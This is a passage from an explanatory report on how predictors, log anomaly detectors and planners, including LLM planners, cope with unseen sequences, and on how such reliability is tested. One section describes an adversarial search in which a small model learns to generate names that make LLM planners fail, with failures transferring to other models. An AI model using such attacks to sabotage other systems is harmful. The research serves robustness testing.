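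*VoBERT* (Hofman, 2023) found a similar weakness in LogBERT, a transformer-based detector. Hofman moved sequences between the training and test sets until more than 80% of the normal test sequences contained unseen event types, up from 1%. LogBERT's score, a correlation between its output and the correct labels, dropped by 90%. Hofman concluded that LogBERT's earlier success had depended on a simple rule that worked only under specific conditions. On security data from a large bank, that rule did worse than random guessing.

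Newer tests found a similar result. *TriCalRAG* (2026) trained DeepLog on 240 normal sequences per dataset. DeepLog's F1 score was 0.91 when the normal test sequences came from its training set and 0.70 when they were new to it. Half of the test sequences were faulty, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.67.

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, trained six detectors on labelled examples of normal and faulty sessions. They scored each detector's ranking of the test sessions by average precision, which is 1 if every fault ranks above every normal session and close to the share of faults if the order is random. In an ordinary random split of HDFS, 99.95% of test sessions had the same event counts as some training session. The LSTM scored 0.999 and a simple linear model of the counts scored 0.991. When all sessions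 with the same counts were kept on the same side of the split, the LSTM's score fell to 0.627 and the linear model's to 0.867. Scores varied widely among the five splits, but the LSTM had no visible advantage on unfamiliar counts.

On BGL, the best detector depended on how the system had changed. Of the 2,746 event types in BGL, 1,222 first appeared after the training period, and 55.5% of the faulty stretches of log in the test contained at least one of them. The LSTM received every new type as the same "unknown" code and scored 0.236, compared with 0.946 when the data were split at random. A set of decision trees that used the words in the messages scored 0.676. The wording of a new message can connect it with known ones, much as product titles helped recommenders with new items.

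### Most new sequences are harmless

A detector that raised an alarm only the first time each distinct HDFS sequence appeared would raise 26,814 alarms, 81% of them false. It would also miss every repeat of a faulty sequence.

Xiao and colleagues divided BGL into stretches of 100 log lines. About 27% of these stretches have an order of events that occurs nowhere else in the dataset, but only 10% of all stretches contain a fault. If a system raised an alarm for every unique stretch, at least 63% of the alarms would be false, even if every fault were in a unique stretch. The problem gets worse as sequences get longer and more varied. In the office log BPI15, an alarm for every new prefix would go off at 84% of all steps.

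More advanced detectors make similar errors. *LogNEO* (2026), which presents a detector built on a language model, examined 50 of the detector's false alarms on HDFS. In 62% of them, the sequence was rare but valid, such as an emergency recovery of a block. The paper also examined 50 faults that the detector had missed. In 71% of those, the order of events was normal and the only sign of the fault was a number within a message, and the detector didn't use those numbers.

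### A guarantee, and when it holds

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Suppose the insurer wants sets that contain the actual next step at least 90% of the time:

1. It sets aside 99 cases that the model hasn't trained on, and takes one prefix from each.
2. For each prefix, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the step that actually came next. A high score means that the step was a surprise.
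3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new case, the set includes every step that would score at most 0.85, which means every step with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives D 70%, C1 20% and C2 10%, the set is D and C1. A set with many steps is a warning that the model can't narrow down the answer.

If the new case is no different in kind from the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the general rule that, with n existing scores and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The argument doesn't require a good model, but a poor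 one produces larger sets.

The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of what we observe. A sequence that is merely absent from the training data can meet this condition, because some of the 99 calibration cases were also absent from it. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, the sets could contain the right step for 95% of familiar cases and 45% of unfamiliar ones and still reach 90% overall.

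If half of the cases become unfamiliar, the same sets will be right only 70% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general form of this failure, in which coverage is too low because a harder kind of case has become more common. A new kind of sequence can make the sets wrong even more often, since the 99 scores contain no information about it. If the next step is an activity outside the model's list, no set can contain it. A set can also be small when the model is confidently wrong. After eight reminders, for instance, the model in the earlier example would offer only "refuse".

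Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix of cases. It weights each calibration case by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. If the share of unfamiliar cases rises from 10% to 50%, unfamiliar calibration cases get a weight of 5 and familiar ones about 0.56. This raises the cut-off, which makes the prediction sets larger and restores the 90% guarantee.

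This works only if the weights are correct and the same input still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. It can't handle kinds of cases that never occurred under the old conditions, because calculating their weights would require dividing by zero. The weights are also hard to estimate when the number of possible sequences is enormous, a problem that *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says has held back practical use. When conditions drift gradually, one can instead give recent calibration cases more weight.

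Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no description of the change. It makes the sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. For a 90% target, a miss moves the setting nine times as far as a success does, so the two balance when one set in ten is wrong. According to *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), the method gives valid sets under unknown changes without assuming exchangeability. However, only the long-run frequency recovers, so the first cases after a change can all be misses, and even this recovery requires the system to learn the right answer after each prediction.

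### What to do after a warning

A system that abstains avoids some errors but also withholds some correct answers. On the BPIC17 loan log, MPPN is 91% accurate overall and 83% accurate on unseen prefixes. If it abstained on the unseen prefixes, about 200 in every 1,000, its errors would fall from 88 to about 53, but it would also lose about 165 correct forecasts. Abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong forecast does nearly five times as much harm as a correct one does good.

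A system can refer unfamiliar cases to a person instead of discarding them, and storing the answers can reduce that person's work. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) describes one such system, LogCluster, which checks whether a sequence has occurred before so that engineers can concentrate on the new ones. In HDFS, judging each distinct sequence once would take 26,814 reviews instead of 575,061. Judging each distinct set of event counts once would take only 666, but some sessions would be misjudged, because 546 sessions, 316 of them faulty, have counts that occur in both normal and faulty sessions.

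Xiao and colleagues measured what people would find if they could review only the most suspicious cases from an unfamiliar system. They trained decision trees on another system's labelled faults and used them to rank the unfamiliar system's logs. They gave the trees the unfamiliar system's messages but not its fault labels.

| New system | Cases reviewed (top 5%) | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
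| BGL | about 2,370 | about 750 (16%) | about 4,050 |
| HDFS | about 28,750 | about 3,720 (22%) | about 13,120 |

Reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cases would have found 5% of the faults, so the ranking found three to four times as many. Most faults still went unreviewed. In BGL this was partly unavoidable, because there were twice as many faults as reviews, but a perfect ranking of HDFS would have found every fault. The HDFS result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average.

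If nobody can respond in time, the system needs a cautious rule to follow. A shop can show its bestsellers with little risk. A car can slow down, but a driving planner that stops behind a crash site may stay there, and hard braking on a motorway is itself dangerous. The rule therefore has to be safe in the situations that trigger the warning, which are the ones its designers know least about. The designers also have to plan for many warnings at once. A single software update can make thousands of log sequences unfamiliar on the same day, and reviewers could then face a backlog like Waymo's.

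## How is reliability on unseen sequences tested, and what can a test show?

Before developers rely on a predictor or planner, they need to know how often it fails on sequences it has never seen. They can only estimate this from sequences they already have or can create, so they hold some back from training and treat them as new. The estimate depends heavily on which sequences they hold back.

### Holding back part of the record

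A random split assigns each case to the training or test set by chance. That may be enough for an office if next month will resemble last month, but it rarely tests a system on sequences it hasn't seen.

A split by time means training on earlier cases and testing on later ones, as in real use. This doesn't guarantee that the test sequences are new either, as Abb and colleagues found with office logs. The cut also has to fall on the same date for everyone, which it doesn't when recommender researchers hold back each person's last choice.

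If accuracy drops after the cut, the later cases may contain rarer sequences or new items, or the process may have changed. Average accuracy doesn't show which of these caused the drop. A single cut also tests only one period, so the score depends on whether anything changed during it. Peng and colleagues tested on several successive periods, which shows how much the score varies.

Researchers withhold a variant by removing every copy of a chosen sequence from the training data. The system then can't answer correctly by recalling the whole sequence, but the training data still contains similar sequences, such as the same one with two steps swapped.

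Researchers can withhold a combination by keeping two known parts apart during training, as SCAN does with "jump" and "twice". The result applies only to the withheld combination. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) notes that the same network's score varies greatly across SCAN's tests, and that it isn't clear which test is most relevant.

A failure on longer sequences is hard to interpret. The network may have ended its output too early, as on SCAN, or the longer sequences may contain a different mix of parts than the training sequences did.

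### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) describe a way to test a network on many new combinations at once while keeping the individual parts about as common in the test as in training. Their benchmark, CFQ, has 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies, each of which the network must translate into a database query.

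Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test set could contain "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Every part is equally common in both sets, but the combinations differ.

A program generated the CFQ questions from 443 rules and recorded how it combined them. Keysers and colleagues call each rule an atom and each connected group of rules a compound. They measure how much the training and test sets differ with this formula:

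divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set, and qₖ is its share in the test set. The divergence is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats both sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the result depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all.

Suppose the test set is 10% compound X and 90% compound Y. If the training set is 90% X and 10% Y, the compound divergence is only 0.15. If the training set has no Y, the divergence is 0.87.

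Keysers and colleagues built their splits in three steps:

1. Start with an empty training set and an empty test set.
2. Add one example at a time to one set or the other, choosing the example that brings both divergences closest to their targets.
3. Occasionally remove an example, in case an early choice prevents a better split.

The hardest splits have an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest possible compound divergence. The table compares them with simpler splits.

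| How the test set differs | CFQ: atoms | CFQ: compounds | SCAN: atoms | SCAN: compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Withheld answer patterns | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| Longer answers | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Maximum compound divergence (average of three) | 0.020 | 0.704 | 0.016 | 0.735 |

The second row shows that withholding a variant from training can change the test very little. None of the answer patterns in that CFQ test set occurs in training, but the smaller combinations within those patterns are almost as familiar as in a random split.

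Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM and two kinds of transformer on about 96,000 CFQ questions. The networks answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly on the random split, but only 15% to 19% on the splits with maximum compound divergence. On SCAN, accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 1% and 6%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the accuracy of networks designed specifically for compositional generalization also falls as compound divergence rises.

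As with SCAN, the scores may not apply to a language model that has read similar text elsewhere. They also depend on which split is used. The networks got 29% to 37% right on the first of the three CFQ splits, so the other two must have been much harder.

The choice of settings, as well as the networks' design, may have lowered the scores. Keysers and colleagues tuned their networks on a random split, because tuning on questions that resemble the test would reveal which combinations to expect. But in the artificial offices that Peeperkorn and colleagues studied, tuning on random cases favored networks that memorized.

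The method requires knowing the rules behind each example. In an office log, one could treat activities as atoms and runs of two or three activities as compounds, although some of those combinations might be forbidden. The score would measure how well the system handles very unfamiliar combinations, but it would not predict accuracy in normal use, where most combinations are familiar.

### When the training data are unknown

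Researchers can't make such a split for a large language model if its developer keeps the training data secret. Instead, they can use tasks written after the model's training cutoff, generate new tasks, or rename the parts of existing ones.

If a test was written after a model's training data was collected, the data cannot contain an exact copy of it, but may contain older tasks of the same design. The test loses this advantage once newer models train on it. A generator can produce as many new tasks as needed, but the model may have practised tasks of the same kind. Renaming hides familiar words but leaves the task's structure unchanged.

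Corrêa and colleagues used both new tasks and renaming when they compared language models with classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognized four of the eight domains after the renaming.

With random names, the model solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognized, down from 104, and seven fewer in the others, down from 141. Recognizing a domain therefore did not visibly reduce the effect of renaming, though differences of a few tasks could be chance. In Transport, one of the four, the model solved four more tasks with the random names.

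GPT-5's larger drop doesn't prove that it had memorized the tasks, because it may use the ordinary meanings of words to keep track of a plan. Comparing published tasks with new ones that use the same kind of names rules out this explanation. If a model solves 90 of 100 published tasks but only 70 of 100 equally difficult new ones, it had probably seen the published tasks before.

### Why a good match with the recording can mislead

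For planners, the scoring method can matter as much as the choice of test cases. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network called PDM-Open that receives only the car's recent movements and the centre line of its route. PDM-Open matched the recorded human drivers better than any other planner tested in the paper, even though it had no information about other road users.

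| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| IDM rule with gentler acceleration | 48 | 66 | 54 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Making the IDM rule accelerate more gently improved its match with the recordings but made it drive worse. The last row shows that closed-loop simulation also has faults. The human path scored only 80 when traffic reacted, probably because the simulated vehicles behaved differently from the ones the human had responded to.

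*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for the mismatch. An open-loop test covers only situations that the human driver reached, not those that the planner's own errors would create. It can also penalize a sensible alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and it usually leaves out how other road users would respond.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for 83 planners. The two had almost no correlation when the open-loop score measured distance from the human path. A better open-loop test simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores it for collisions, progress and comfort. This score accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores.

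Cao and colleagues raised that figure to about 80% by adding a second stage, which tests whether the planner can recover from small errors. They prepared in advance a range of situations the car could be in after four seconds. The planner had to plan again from each, and the situations closest to the end of its first path counted most. But the 83 planners are variants of only five basic designs, so the correlation may be weaker for a new design.

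Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores from NAVSIM, an open-loop test of the better kind, with those from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator. Across eight planners, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means both tests rank the planners in the same order. For distance from the human path, they report a correlation with closed-loop scores of −0.36 across seven planners, where −1 is ideal because smaller distances are better. The seven pairs in their table give about −0.14. With either figure, seven planners are too few to establish that no relationship exists.

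Even with the correlation of 0.90, a system's rank can drop from one benchmark to the other. SafeDrive had the best collision score in NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but it came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving. Driving slightly too slowly has little effect on the score in a four-second test, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Each penalty for slowness multiplies the route's score by 0.7, so two of them roughly halve it.

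Open-loop tests are useful for ruling out weak planners with little effort, if they score both safety and progress. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test based on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts to the planner.

### Searching for failures

An adversarial search looks for inputs that make a system fail, as the Go adversary did against KataGo. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, applied this approach to renamed planning tasks. They trained a small language model to generate names for actions and objects, rewarding it when another model's plan failed and also for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. They used a classical solver to confirm that every task remained solvable.

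The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 produced a valid plan on the first attempt.

| Task | Original names | Random words | Names found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |

The weakness was much greater than random renaming had shown, especially in the first two tasks. The names found by the search also made other models fail more often. On the door task, the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93% to 16%, although the search had not used that model.

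When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the names into ordinary words, it recovered most of the meanings and then planned well using its translation. The search therefore found a specific weakness, and translating the names before planning might reduce it.

The 86% failure rate on the door task overstates what users would experience, because the search chose names that cause failures. If such names appeared in one task in 1,000 and all the others had ordinary names, with a 17% failure rate, the overall failure rate would be 0.999 × 17% + 0.001 × 86%, or 17.07%. The search result therefore barely changes the estimate for ordinary use, but an opponent who controls the names could raise the rate to 86%.

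A search that finds no failures doesn't set an upper limit on them, because it may have been too short or aimed at the wrong weakness. For example, the KataGo version that beat every earlier adversary still lost to a newly trained one. Researchers should therefore report what the search could change and how many attempts it made.

### How much does a clean test prove?

If a system fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

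(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 runs about one time in 20.

A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the developers then fixed the fault, they would need 300 new runs without a failure to claim 1% again. Repeating the old runs successfully would not be enough, because they would have adapted the system to those runs.

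The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If 30 of the 300 clean runs contained an unseen transition, the upper bound on the failure rate for such runs is about 10%. If only three did, it is 63%.

The trials must also be independent. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, 2026) took a planner trained on city streets and tested it in ten withheld locations, including motorways, with ten starting conditions at each. If a planner completed all 100 drives, the formula would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. But if success depends almost entirely on the road layout, there are effectively only ten trials, and the bound is 26%.

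Rare events make random testing impractical. If a dangerous event happens once in 10,000 drives, a test of 300 random drives has only a 3% chance of including it, and collecting 300 examples would take about three million drives.

Staging the event is much quicker. After 300 varied staged runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate during the event is about 1%, which amounts to at most one such failure per million drives. This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how often the event happens and assumes that the staged versions resemble the real ones.

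Staged tests can't cover events that nobody has thought of. To show directly that a car has fewer than one serious failure per million hours, a company would need about three million hours of representative driving without a serious failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than three years to do this, and an important software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

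### Unknown hazards and scenario libraries

The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise in a road vehicle even when no part is broken, for instance because a planner misjudges an unusual scene. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), its requirements include the following:

- Developers set acceptance criteria for any risk that remains.
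- They test the potentially hazardous scenarios they have identified.
- They show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios also meets the criteria.
- They monitor vehicles in use, for example to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

The third requirement is the hardest because nobody can write a specific test for an unknown scenario. Developers can drive in representative conditions, where unknown scenarios should occur about as often as in normal use, and apply a statistical bound to the results. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says the remaining risk should be no greater than that of a competent human driver or the system being replaced. It also recommends setting coverage and statistical confidence targets for each class of scenario.

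Testers can also search for unknown scenarios systematically, but each search has a limited scope. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes several such methods, including one that covers only junctions.

A scenario library's coverage figure is the share of listed scenario types that the library contains, so it doesn't measure unknown risk. A library with 36 of the 40 types on a list covers 90% of that list, but not necessarily 90% of what happens on the road, since one of the four missing types may be common and the list itself may be incomplete. The figure also doesn't show whether the planner passed the tests.

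Coverage also depends on how much detail the list includes. Suppose 20 features describe a scenario, such as the weather and the road layout, and each has five possible values. There are only 4,750 ways to pick two features and a value for each, so a library of moderate size could include them all. It would still contain almost none of the roughly 95 trillion complete combinations. A claim of full coverage is therefore meaningful only if testers specify what the library covers, such as pairs of values or complete combinations.

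The Good-Turing estimate can indicate how often scenarios of unseen types will occur. If developers classify 10,000 scenarios from random drives and 50 types occur exactly once, about 0.5% of future scenarios should be of new types, provided that driving conditions stay the same. The estimate doesn't show how many of the new types are dangerous.

### What a usable report contains

A report on an office predictor could present its results as in the following table, which uses invented figures for 1,000 test prefixes.

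| What is new | Cases | Network correct | Lookup baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 850 | 765 (90%) | 757 (89%) |
| The prefix | 120 | 90 (75%) | 78 (65%) |
| The transition to the next action | 25 | 5 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| The next action itself | 5 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 835 (83.5%) |

The full table shows that the network has hardly any advantage over the baseline on familiar cases but leads by ten points on new prefixes. Reporting only the last row would suggest that the network is slightly better everywhere. The baseline must score zero on new transitions because it can only repeat recorded ones.

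These percentages are uncertain because they come from few cases. The network got five of 25 new transitions right, so its true accuracy on new transitions could plausibly be from 7% to 41%. It got none of five new actions right, but its true accuracy on new actions could still be as high as 45%.

A process can change without producing new prefixes, and the table won't show such a change, so the report should also give results for successive periods. For a planner, the percentages should come from closed-loop tests, with a simple rule-based planner in place of the lookup table. Each independent scene should count as one case, however many times the planner drove through it.
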